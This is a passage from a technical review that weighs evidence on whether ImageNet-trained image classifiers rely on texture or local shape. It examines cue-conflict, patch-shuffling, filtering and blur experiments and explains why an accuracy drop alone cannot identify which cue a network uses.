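The ratio problem is less serious for the result from stylised training. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images was almost five times as accurate on such images as the ordinary network, so it had not merely lost its ability to use texture.

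To replace the ratio, Kim and colleagues built a test with separate images for shape and texture. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside an object. A network's score for each cue is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct class's position among all the network's answers. A network that ranks the correct class first for one image and fourth for another scores (1 + 1/4)/2, or 0.625. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

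The new test measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, using ten classes chosen for their distinctive shapes and ten others chosen for their distinctive textures. A ResNet-50 could recognise both cues equally well and still classify by texture whenever the two conflict, so the drop to 0.49 does not refute the earlier result.

### What survives, and what it implies for blur

A narrower claim still holds despite the objections. When a picture combines the layout of one object with the local patterns of another, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks follow the local patterns far more often than people do. They also make little use of global shape, according to both Baker and colleagues' experiments and the BagNet results. The exact percentages don't measure a general trait, because they change with the background, the labels and the choice of textures. The test also doesn't separate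 surface texture from small object parts.

A network that favours texture when texture and shape conflict may also not depend on texture in ordinary images, where the two usually agree. Jiang and colleagues point out that a network can encode shape in its intermediate layers even when texture determines its answer. For example, a tabby's ears and fur both indicate a cat, so the network might still recognise the animal after blur has removed the fur's texture. Measuring how much a network relies on each cue requires tests that suppress one cue at a time. Jiang and colleagues try to make such tests fairer by matching how much class information the texture and shape alterations remove.

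Geirhos and colleagues' own blur results are hard to reconcile with the texture view. They trained a ResNet-50 on stylised images to make it prefer shape. It was more vulnerable to blur than an ordinary ResNet-50, although it withstood almost every other distortion better. If blur lowered accuracy mainly by removing texture, the stylised network should have coped with it better. On ImageNet-C's defocus blur, their error scores convert to an accuracy of about 27% for the stylised network and 39% for the ordinary one. Part of the gap arises because the stylised network is less accurate on sharp photographs (60% compared with 76%), but it also retained a smaller share of its accuracy under blur (about 45% compared with 51%).

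Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the stylised network came to rely on sharp edges. If so, a network can lose accuracy under blur because it depends on contours. Training on ordinary and stylised images together gave higher accuracy under defocus blur, about 43%, so stylised images don't always make a network more sensitive to blur. Still, a large loss under blur is not a reliable sign that a network classifies mainly by texture.

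## The case that they rely mainly on local shape

In a study presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Burgert and colleagues argue that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks favour texture when cues conflict but still depend on small contours and parts to recognise ordinary photographs. The researchers weakened one cue at a time, and the networks lost the most accuracy when the alteration broke up local shape.

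The project began as an attempt to compare networks for everyday photographs with networks for satellite images, according to *Rethinking how models "see"*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of the four authors work. The cue-conflict test was unsuitable because it only covers everyday objects.

### Preference and reliance

The cue-conflict test measures preference, but Burgert and colleagues are interested in reliance, meaning how much recognition of ordinary photographs depends on a cue. A network may prefer a cue because it is conspicuous, even if another cue distinguishes the classes better.

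An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose fur adds 4 points each to a network's scores for "cat" and "dog". A cat's ears and face add 3 points to "cat" alone, and elephant skin adds 4 to "elephant".

| Picture | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | cat 7, dog 4 | cat |
| Cat without its fur texture | cat 3, dog 0 | cat |
| Cat without recognisable ears and face | cat 4, dog 4 | undecided |
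| Cat with elephant skin | elephant 4, cat 3 | elephant |

This network classifies by texture in a cue-conflict test but relies on shape in a suppression test, because it can still recognise the animal without the fur but not without the ears and face. So the 78% texture preference that Geirhos and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 doesn't contradict a suppression test that indicates reliance on shape.

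### Six ways to weaken a cue

Burgert and colleagues used two alterations for each cue.

| Alteration | Target | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffling | Shape | Cuts the photograph into square tiles and rearranges them at random |
| Patch rotation | Shape | Leaves each tile in its place but turns it |
| Bilateral filter | Texture | Averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour |
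| Gaussian blur | Texture | Averages each pixel with all its neighbours, whatever their colour |
| Greyscale conversion | Colour | Replaces colours by brightness |
| Channel shuffling | Colour | Swaps the red, green and blue values |

The main test used patch shuffling, the bilateral filter and greyscale conversion. The other three served as a check.

The number of tiles determines which kind of shape survives shuffling. On a 224-pixel photograph, tiles are about 75 pixels wide in a 3-by-3 grid and about 37 pixels wide in a 6-by-6 grid. Burgert and colleagues treat the first grid as a test of global shape and the second as a test of local shape. A cat's ear 25 pixels across, placed at random, has a 44% chance of staying in one piece on the coarse grid and an 11% chance on the fine one. For an eye 8 pixels across, the chances are 80% and 62%. The coarse grid therefore damages some local shape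 too, though less than the fine grid does.

The bilateral filter gives each neighbouring pixel the weight

w = exp(−d² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−c² / 2σ_c²)

where d is the distance to the neighbour in pixels and c is the difference in colour. Burgert and colleagues set σₛ to 75 and σ_c to 170, with a window 12 pixels across. Distance hardly matters in such a small window, so colour decides almost everything. If c is the straight-line distance between the two sets of colour values, a black pixel beside a white one gets only 3% of the weight of another white pixel. A pixel of green lawn (60, 170, 57) beside the cat's ginger coat (200, 100, 50) gets 65%. The filter therefore spares strong edges but softens moderate ones along with the texture.

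### Twenty people and twelve networks

The networks and the people classified the same 800 photographs into 16 everyday categories. Each of the 20 participants saw each photograph in only one of five versions: original, coarsely shuffled, finely shuffled, filtered or grey. Four people saw each altered photograph, which gives about 3,200 human answers per version.

Participants saw a small square for 300 milliseconds to fix their gaze, then the photograph for 200 milliseconds and a noise pattern for another 200. They then clicked on one of 16 category names or on "not clear". After every 100 photographs, the researchers checked participants' attention by telling them to click on a category other than the one they were about to see, and discarded the results of those who failed. The table shows retained accuracy.

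| Network or people | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Bilateral filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6% | 42.3% | 89.7% |
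| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Such figures make sense as ratios of accuracy on the altered images to accuracy on the originals. The captions of two tables in the paper's appendix call them plain accuracy, but that can't be right, because EfficientNet-B5 would then have classified 98.7% of the greyscale photographs correctly and only 85.6% of the originals, and people too would have done better without colour. Read as a ratio, the 27.6% for ResNet-50 with basic training means an accuracy of about 26% on fine tiles. People's accuracy fell from 96.9% on the originals to about 74% on fine tiles.

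Fine shuffling reduced accuracy the most for every network, and for people as well. ResNet-50 with basic training lost between a sixth and a fifth of its accuracy with either the bilateral filter or the coarse shuffle, but almost three quarters with the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and suggest that the texture preference in the cue-conflict test may have reflected this dependence.

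The coarse shuffle is a weak test of global shape, because people kept nearly all their accuracy on it even though they overwhelmingly chose shape in the cue-conflict test. Perhaps the task is so easy that people don't need an object's overall arrangement, or perhaps a 75-pixel tile often shows enough of a head or a wheel to identify the object.

### Modern training with the same architecture

The two ResNet-50s have the same design, yet one retained 28% on fine tiles and the other 62%. The first went through the training photographs 100 times, with only random cropping and mirroring to vary them. The second went through them 600 times, with much stronger alterations. Burgert and colleagues infer that heavy reliance on local shape is not built into the architecture. But some other convolutional networks with modern training recipes, such as MobileNetV3, still did badly.

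The alterations used in modern training may resemble shuffling. One of them, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, so the network learns to name objects from pieces with straight, artificial borders. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues list, eight of the networks were trained with CutMix and four without it. On fine tiles, the eight retained between 44% and 76%, and the four between 22% and 42%. The networks differ in many other ways, but the two ranges don't overlap. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that training alterations can resemble test alterations, and give the example of Cutout, which blanks out part of each photograph.

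A network can rely less on intact local shape without being worse at using shape. In the separate contour and texture tests by Kim and colleagues, where 1 is a perfect score, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 on contours and 0.57 on textures. Versions with modern training scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on contours and between 0.60 and 0.74 on textures. These versions were better at using contours, and if a network recognises each surviving fragment better, its performance should also drop less when the fragments are out of order.

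This complicates another of Kim and colleagues' findings. They checked whether several tests detect a shift towards shape after training meant to encourage its use. After training with shape-focused alterations, the test by Burgert and colleagues apparently showed a shift towards texture instead, which Kim and colleagues count against the test. But if the training made the networks more tolerant of broken contours, a suppression test should show lower reliance on shape, even though the networks had learned more about it.

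### All 1,000 classes, and two cues at once

Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the ResNet-50 with basic training retained an average of 62% under the bilateral filter and 24% under the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues also found that the shuffle did more harm than the filter in 88.0% of classes and more harm than greyscale in 94.2%. The filter did more harm than greyscale in 77.6%.

The exceptions, which depended unusually little on local shape, include corn, zebra, guacamole, spider's web, bookstall and stone wall. This makes sense for most of them, because they look much the same after rearrangement. The list also includes "Appenzeller (cheese)", but ImageNet's Appenzeller is a dog. The classes that depended unusually strongly on texture include the bath towel, the stingray, the American alligator and the Chesapeake Bay retriever. As with the colour-dependent classes, some of these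 may be listed by chance.

The researchers also weakened two cues at a time, using a ResNet-50 that they had pretrained on ImageNet and trained further on smaller sets of everyday photographs. Accuracy was highest when filtering and greyscale left mainly shape, lower when shuffling and greyscale left mainly texture, and close to zero when shuffling and filtering left mainly colour.

The last result suggests that colour alone is of little use to these networks. The comparison between shape and texture is less informative because it uses the same filter and shuffle as before, with greyscale added to both, so any unfairness in the original comparison remains.

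### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues' comparison across fields is some evidence against the idea that shuffling is simply harsher than filtering for any network on any pictures. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five sets of medical images and five sets of satellite and aerial images, and subtracted chance accuracy to make the results comparable.

| Images | Shuffling | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
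|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Largest loss | Small loss | Small loss |
| Medical images | Smaller loss than for photographs | Moderate loss in some sets, little in others | Large loss in most sets |
| Satellite and aerial images | Smaller loss than for photographs | Large loss | Notable loss |

The networks all had the same design, so the differences must come from the images and from what the networks learned from them. The differences also fit the tasks, since a doctor may need the colour of stained tissue, and farmland or housing seen from above is a repeated pattern with no characteristic outline. Starting from ImageNet weights changed the satellite results somewhat. Filtering or greyscale did up to 20% less damage, and shuffling did up to 7% more.

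However, the fields may differ in how much useful information each alteration removes, as well as in what the networks rely on. A clock is still recognisable in a smoothed photograph, while a smoothed image of crops may be just a plain green square.

### Grid lines and broken texture

Shuffling adds straight borders where unrelated tiles meet. A network that has never seen such borders might fail because of them, even if it doesn't need local shape. To test this, Burgert and colleagues took the borders from a shuffled photograph, in strips two pixels wide, and laid them over the unshuffled original. The table compares these overlays with real shuffling. The figures must again be retained accuracy, since some exceed the networks' accuracy on the originals.

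| Network | Grid | Lines only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 2 by 2 | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| | 4 by 4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| | 8 by 8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 2 by 2 | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| | 4 by 4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| | 8 by 8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 2 by 2 | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| | 4 by 4 | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| | 8 by 8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

On the 8-by-8 grid, ResNet-50 with basic training lost 46 points when lines were drawn over the image without shuffling, about half of the 93 it lost to shuffling. Burgert and colleagues reply that the lines also interrupt some contours, and that shuffling does clearly more harm. Both arguments are fair. The lines also hide some of the object, since they cover about 12% of the picture at this grid size. The reply is convincing for ConvNeXtV2, which lost only 9 points to the lines but 65 to shuffling.

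The case is less convincing for the ResNet-50s. With modern training, lines account for as much as two thirds of the loss on the 8-by-8 grid and four fifths on the 4-by-4 grid. We can't isolate the effect of shape by subtracting one loss from the other, because the two kinds of damage may not add up. But a sizeable part of the loss attributed to local shape in the main test could come from the borders. Burgert and colleagues didn't report this control for the 6-by-6 grid, which supplies their main figure.

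The modern ResNet-50 handled lines on the finest grid hardly better than the basic one (55% and 54%), but it retained five times as much accuracy after shuffling. Its advantage on shuffled images therefore can't be due only to familiarity with straight borders.

Shuffling also damages texture. The pixels inside each tile stay the same, but a pattern is recognisable only over a large enough area, and a 37-pixel tile holds only about two of the tabby's stripes. BagNets score small patches of a photograph and ignore their arrangement, but only about 2% of the 33-pixel patches that a BagNet examines would fit inside a single tile of the 6-by-6 grid. The rest would contain a border between tiles, so a BagNet could lose a lot of accuracy whether it was using the texture or the shapes in those patches. Kayyam makes the related point that it is much harder to remove shape while keeping texture than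 to do the reverse.

### The choice of photographs

Choosing most of the 800 photographs by a ResNet-50's confidence seems to have favoured the basic ResNet-50. It scored higher on the original photographs than the version with modern training (95.4% against 93.1%), although it scores lower on ImageNet as a whole (74.2% against 80.4%).

That makes the exact percentages and small differences between networks doubtful. It doesn't explain why fine shuffling did more harm than filtering, because the 1,000-class test didn't select confident cases and still produced the same order, with a gap of 38 points.

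### The choice of filter

The 80% that ResNet-50 retained "without texture" comes from a filter that spares edges and leaves some texture behind, which a network that relied on texture could have used. Kayyam objects that this test fully removes neither cue, so what remains confuses the interpretation. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that their alterations reduce a cue without eliminating it and may introduce artefacts.

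Gaussian blur is harsher. Burgert and colleagues report that replacing all three main alterations with their alternatives gave very similar patterns on everyday photographs, but they show this only in graphs. The closest figure is the 64% that Jiang and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 at sigma 2. It comes from a different copy of the network and possibly different photographs, but it is still far above the 28% for fine shuffling. Heavier blur would close the gap, but it would also remove local shape.

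With other alterations, the order reverses. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) removed texture by edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. After 16,384 steps, surfaces are nearly smooth but the main outlines remain. To break up shape, they divided each image into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a randomly chosen piece of the same image. They used 1,200 images from 16 classes.

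| Network | Retained without texture | Retained with shape broken up |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 23% | 79% |
| ResNet-101 | 33% | 86% |
| ConvNeXt (large) | 84% | 97% |

Burgert and colleagues' reasoning implies that these networks rely mainly on texture. Yet the average cell is only slightly larger than a tile of the 6-by-6 grid, so average fragment size can't explain the difference. Some of the irregular cells are large enough to hold a whole part, and random filling can show the same part several times. The networks and the scoring also differed.

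The shape of the shuffled tiles also affects accuracy. Heinert and colleagues shuffled square tiles on an 8-by-8 grid and diamond-shaped tiles of similar size. Averaged over 43 networks, accuracy was 69% with squares and 34% with diamonds, although both break up objects to about the same degree.

Heinert and colleagues divide each network's shape and texture accuracies by the respective averages over all the networks, so their score shows only whether a network leans more towards shape than the others do. This score ranked networks in nearly the same order as the cue-conflict test, with a correlation of 0.905. A preference for texture is not the same as reliance on it, but networks that classify by texture more often when the cues conflict also tend to do worse without it.

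## The case that an accuracy drop cannot by itself identify a cue

Burgert et al. and Heinert et al. report conflicting results. A sceptic would say that neither set of accuracy drops identifies a cue, because the size of a drop depends on several things.

### Four causes behind one number

Suppose blur lowers a classifier's accuracy on cat photographs from 90% to 60%. At least four things affect the size of that drop:

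- **Use of the cue.** The network may recognise cats by the fine strands of their fur, which blur wipes out.
- **Information removed.** The network may use fur only a little, but the same blur also removes the whiskers and smears the pupils.
- **Strangeness.** Everything the network needs may still be in the picture, but a network trained on sharp photographs can respond wrongly to soft edges.
- **Combination of cues.** If fur or ears alone are enough, losing the fur costs almost nothing. If the network needs both, losing the fur costs a great deal.

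A 30-point drop in accuracy depends on four unknown quantities, so the drop alone cannot determine any one of them. Jiang and colleagues make this argument for two of them, how much the model uses the cue and how much information the alteration removes, but how unfamiliar the altered images are to the model can matter just as much. For example, VGG-16 did much worse when Vasiljevic and colleagues enlarged their blurred photographs, although enlarging removes no information.

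Comparisons help only partly. Testing several networks on the same blurred photographs keeps the removed information constant, but the networks can still differ in the other three respects. A single network can instead be tested with both blur and shuffled tiles, but these operations remove different amounts of information and make the images look strange in different ways.

### Two invented networks

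The combination of cues is the easiest of the four to overlook. The table describes two imaginary networks. Network A can use either shape or texture, and network B needs both.

| Cues left in the image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture | 90% | 90% |
| Shape only | 88% | 30% |
| Texture only | 88% | 30% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |

Removing only texture lowers A's accuracy by 2 points and B's by 60, so A retains 98% of its accuracy and B retains 33%. Removing only shape gives the same figures. Network A therefore looks indifferent to both texture and shape, although it fails when both are removed. Network B looks dependent on both, but its two losses add up to 120 points, more than the 85 it has to lose.

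Testing all four combinations exposes the difference. The interaction compares the cost of removing texture while shape is present with the cost of removing it once shape has gone:

interaction = (both − shape only) − (texture only − neither)

- Network A: (90 − 88) − (88 − 5) = 2 − 83 = −81 points
- Network B: (90 − 30) − (30 − 5) = 60 − 25 = +35 points

A negative interaction means that the cues can stand in for each other, and a positive one means that each contributes more when the other is present. Averaged over the cases with and without the other cue, removing texture lowers accuracy by 42.5 points in both networks, which is (2 + 83)/2 for A and (60 + 25)/2 for B. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Because it is the same for both networks, the difference between their single-cue results of 2 and 60 points comes entirely from how they combine their cues.

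The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. In percentage points, B would have no interaction if it scored 30 + 30 − 5 = 55% with both cues. But classifiers add up scores before turning them into probabilities, so log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), may be a fairer scale. On that scale, adding the two cues' contributions gives 78%. More than half of B's 35-point interaction could therefore arise even if B has no special need for both cues together. A's interaction stays strongly negative on either scale.

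The fourth condition, "neither", is also hard to create. Burgert and colleagues found near-zero accuracy after weakening shape and texture together, which would fit either imaginary network. Applying two operations also makes an image stranger than applying one. If that strangeness lowers accuracy, the cues will look more interchangeable than they are.

### Deleting pixels and training again

Researchers who try to explain a network's individual decisions face the same problem. Many of their methods rank an image's pixels by importance, and the usual check is to delete the top-ranked pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) asked whether accuracy falls because information is missing or because the damaged images look odd.

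They replaced the chosen pixels with the average colour in both the training and test images, then trained five ResNet-50s from scratch for each condition. The most useful result here comes from pixels chosen at random.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, no retraining | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, retrained | 63.53% |

Without retraining, the network lost 76 points. Retraining recovered 63 of them, so at most about 13 points of the drop reflect lost information. Someone who saw only the 0.5% figure could have wrongly concluded that the deleted pixels were indispensable.

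A model's accuracy can drop when it loses features that, taken alone, carry no information about the class. Hooker and colleagues showed this with a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features were informative. When they deleted the 12 uninformative features first, the accuracy of a fixed linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be deleted. The likely reason is that all 16 features shared a common source of noise. The fixed model could use the uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the informative ones, and this subtraction failed once the uninformative features were gone.

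Three common methods for ranking pixels appeared to work when the network stayed fixed. But after retraining, deleting the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy less than deleting random ones.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining has limits. The retrained network is a different network and may have learned to use cues that the original did not. The 63 recovered points therefore show that useful information survived, but not which cues the original used. Redundancy also remains a problem, because accuracy may hold steady until the last copy of a piece of information disappears, as in network A. Hooker and colleagues therefore tested deletions of between 10% and 90% of the pixels to look for a sudden fall in accuracy.

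### What goes into the gap

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of numbers, so a researcher who deletes part of an image has to put something in its place. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of this replacement in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 16-by-16-pixel squares and blacked out more and more of the squares.

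ResNet-50 increasingly gave answers such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled one photograph of a flatworm a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. These labels reasonably describe a black grid, which suggests that the network was classifying the black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, its wrong answers had little relation to the answers it originally gave.

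Jain and colleagues compared this with a small vision transformer, which can leave out patches of the image. The transformer mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. A ResNet-50 trained with half of the squares missing also changed its answers much less often than the ordinary ResNet-50.

The ordinary ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first. Jain and colleagues take this as further evidence that the black squares themselves caused the changes. This evidence is weaker than the drift in predictions towards mazes and crosswords, because it depends on how they ranked the squares. They used a saliency map of ResNet-50, and Hooker and colleagues had found that simple maps of this kind ranked pixels no better than chance.

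The choice of filling also affected explanations of the network's decisions. The explanation method LIME switches regions of an image off and on and scores each region by its effect on the network's answer. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight filling colours. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME picked out with different colours agreed hardly more than random selections would.

Jain and colleagues also tried filling the squares with a blurred copy of the photograph, using a 21-pixel kernel and a sigma of 10. The bias became smaller but did not disappear. Because the kernel was so narrow, the actual spread was only 5 or 6 pixels, and they could still roughly recognise fully blurred photographs. The bias may therefore have shrunk only because less information was missing.

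Blurring a whole photograph raises the same difficulty. A transformer's input can omit the patches that show a cat's left paw, but no network's input can omit the cat's texture in this way. Blur replaces the fur with smooth surfaces and soft edges, which can count as evidence for another class. This may be why VGG-16 classified Dodge and Karam's blurred Persian cat as a toy poodle.

### Do networks that prefer shape lose less?

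If the accuracy lost under blur measures reliance on texture, networks that choose shape more often in cue-conflict tests should lose less. Researchers can check this prediction, but it assumes that networks that choose shape more often also rely less on texture. A failed prediction would therefore count against that assumption as well as the texture interpretation of blur.

Gavrikov and Keuper, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. They removed fine detail with a low-pass filter, which deletes spatial frequencies above a limit. The filter has an abrupt cut-off, unlike Gaussian blur, but removes much the same kind of detail. They averaged the retained accuracy over four limits, which were about 11, 22, 33 and 44 cycles per image on 224-pixel images.

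Networks that gave more shape answers tended to retain more accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean that both measures put the networks in the same order. This supports the prediction, but there were clear exceptions. The last column below shows each network's retained share multiplied by its accuracy on the original images.

| Training | Shape bias | Retained, low-pass | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, low-pass |
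|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 63% | 76% | 48% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 56% | 60% | 34% |
| MoCo V3 (pretraining without labels) | 33% | 56% | 75% | 42% |
| Strong adversarial training | 69% | 78% | 56% | 44% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix (heavily altered photographs) | 52% | 84% | 76% | 64% |

The network trained on stylised images chose shape almost four times as often as the ordinary one but retained less of its accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues had found this type of network to be unusually sensitive to blur. MoCo V3 is a similar but less extreme exception.

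Adversarial training, in which a network learns from photographs with small changes designed to mislead it, probably accounts for much of the correlation. Fifteen of the 48 networks belonged to a single adversarially trained series and differed mainly in the strength of the changes. Along the series, shape bias rose from 21% to about 70% and retained accuracy from 62% to 78%. Gavrikov and Keuper note that such changes mostly affect fine detail, so a network that learns to resist them may learn to ignore fine detail in general. That could raise both scores, and it is close to what the texture reading would predict. But the network in the table trained on strong changes still classified fewer low-pass images correctly than the ordinary one. It retained a larger share of its accuracy partly because its accuracy on unfiltered images was lower.

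Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested the prediction by training ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes. They used edge maps (black-and-white drawings of an image's contours) to encourage the use of shape. On 400 cue-conflict images, the edge-trained network gave 193 shape answers and the ordinary one gave 63. Under Gaussian blur, their accuracies were 44.5% and 43.0%, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 test photographs.

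So a threefold increase in shape answers barely improved robustness to blur. Perhaps the edge-trained network, like the stylised one, had learned to depend on sharp contours. If so, the two networks lost similar amounts of accuracy for different reasons, and the drop could not be used to distinguish those reasons.

Mummadi and colleagues also averaged accuracy over the 15 types of image corruption in ImageNet-C. The table lists these averages beside how the networks classified 100 cue-conflict images. All the networks were also trained on ordinary photographs at some stage.

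| Special training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers, fewer than any other specially trained network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles in training produce the robustness and that shape preference is mostly a by-product. They found a similar pattern with ResNet-50, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2.

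Among answers that matched one of the two cues, the most robust network still chose shape in 22 of 35 cases (63%), compared with 22% for the ordinary network. It did prefer shape, though less strongly than the others, so "robustness without shape preference" would overstate the result. The edge-trained network is the better counterexample because it chose shape in 75% of such cases and was the least robust of all.

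The unfamiliarity of blurred images seems to explain much of the accuracy lost to blur in this experiment. Mummadi and colleagues adapted the ordinary network to blurred photographs by adjusting only its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% with its filters unchanged.

### What a controlled drop can still prove

Suppression tests still have some value despite the sceptical argument. If the same network classifies the same photographs before and after an operation, any difference in accuracy must come from the operation. Jiang and colleagues criticise comparisons between unmatched operations, but still regard such tests as "direct evidence that performance depends on the modified information". Blurring modifies information that includes fine texture, small contours and the sharpness of edges. Further controls can narrow down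 the possible causes of an accuracy drop, as Burgert and colleagues did for shuffled tiles by drawing the tile borders over intact photographs.

A small drop can be more informative than a large one. Strangeness normally lowers accuracy, so when the total loss is tiny, neither strangeness nor missing information is likely to have done much harm. In Jiang and colleagues' greyscale test, the transformers DeiT3 and BEiTv2 retained 99.1% and 98.8% of their accuracy. They therefore almost never needed colour to choose among 16 broad categories when everything else in the picture remained. Like network A, they may still have used colour.

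This limit applies to the net change. If greyscale conversion turns 5% of a network's answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point. Counting the photographs that go from right to wrong would give a stricter limit, and would also work for larger losses. If a network still classifies a photograph correctly after blurring, the detail that the blur removed was not necessary for classifying that photograph, whatever caused the errors on the others.

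## Does blur remove only texture, and can it be matched with shape disruption?

It is uncertain whether blur removes mainly texture, and whether it does about as much damage as shape disruption. Unless blur removes mainly texture, a loss of accuracy under blur doesn't indicate that a classifier relies on texture. Comparing that loss with the loss from disrupted shape requires both conditions to hold.

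### What blur does to contours

Gaussian blur softens sharp edges along with fine texture because, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out, it averages neighbouring pixels however different they are. Thin parts lose the most contrast. A whisker one pixel wide keeps about 20% of its contrast at sigma 2, while the stripes of the tabby coat keep 73%. Most people would call the stripes texture and the whisker a part of the cat, so this blur removes some local shape and leaves some texture.

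Burgert and colleagues measured such side effects on 800 ImageNet photographs. They used four metrics, each of which compares an altered greyscale image with its original and equals 1 if nothing has changed:

- Local variance is the average spread of brightness within windows of 11 by 11 pixels.
- High-frequency energy is the share of the image's energy in patterns finer than 11 cycles per image.
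- Edge similarity compares maps of edge strength from the two images, using a standard measure of how alike two pictures are.
- Gradient correlation measures how far brightness rises and falls at the same places in both images.

The first two metrics are meant to track texture, and the other two shape.

| Operation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
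|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian blur (kernel 11, sigma 2) | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Median of the surrounding pixels | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Plain average of the surrounding pixels | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Tiles shuffled, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Tiles rotated, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Gaussian blur removes more fine detail than the bilateral filter but also damages contours more by gradient correlation, though edge similarity is the same for both. Burgert and colleagues chose the bilateral filter for their main test because it best balanced removing detail with preserving contours, and it kept this advantage when they varied the kernel from 5 to 15 pixels.

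None of the four metrics separates texture from contours cleanly. In a picture with no texture, only a straight boundary between a dark and a light area, a window centred on the boundary still loses about 40% of its variance at sigma 2. High-frequency energy has a similar problem. Its cutoff of 11 cycles per image corresponds to a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels, so anything finer counts as high-frequency, including much of the contrast of an eye or an ear. Gradient correlation has the opposite problem. Fur has gradients too, so the correlation falls when the fur disappears, even if every outline survives. The 0.31 for Gaussian blur therefore includes some softened contours, and the 0.58 includes some lost fur.

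The scores of 1.00 for shuffled and rotated tiles may also hide an increase in measured texture. The new borders between tiles add variance and fine detail, but Burgert and colleagues cap both texture metrics at 1.

There is better evidence that blur harms texture more than overall shape. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred cue-conflict images before showing them to networks. At sigma 3, a ResNet-101 with no extra training chose shape in 80% of the answers that matched either shape or texture. A large CLIP transformer rose from 60% without blur to 96% at sigma 2.5, the same as people.

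Wolff and colleagues point out that the score ignores accuracy, but this matters little here because the score can only rise if texture answers become rarer relative to shape answers. A more serious limitation is that the shapes in these images are mostly whole objects. Blur at sigma 3 preserves an elephant's outline much better than its eye, so the result doesn't show that blur preserves local shape.

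### Which frequencies the networks use

If networks used only the finest detail, even a light blur would remove most of what they need. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested which frequencies matter. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20% and added noise confined to a band one octave wide (a doubling of frequency, for example from 28 to 56 cycles per image). Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the noisy images into 16 categories. The researchers measured how much noise in each of seven bands reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the results. The width of the curve is the range of frequencies in which noise reduces accuracy.

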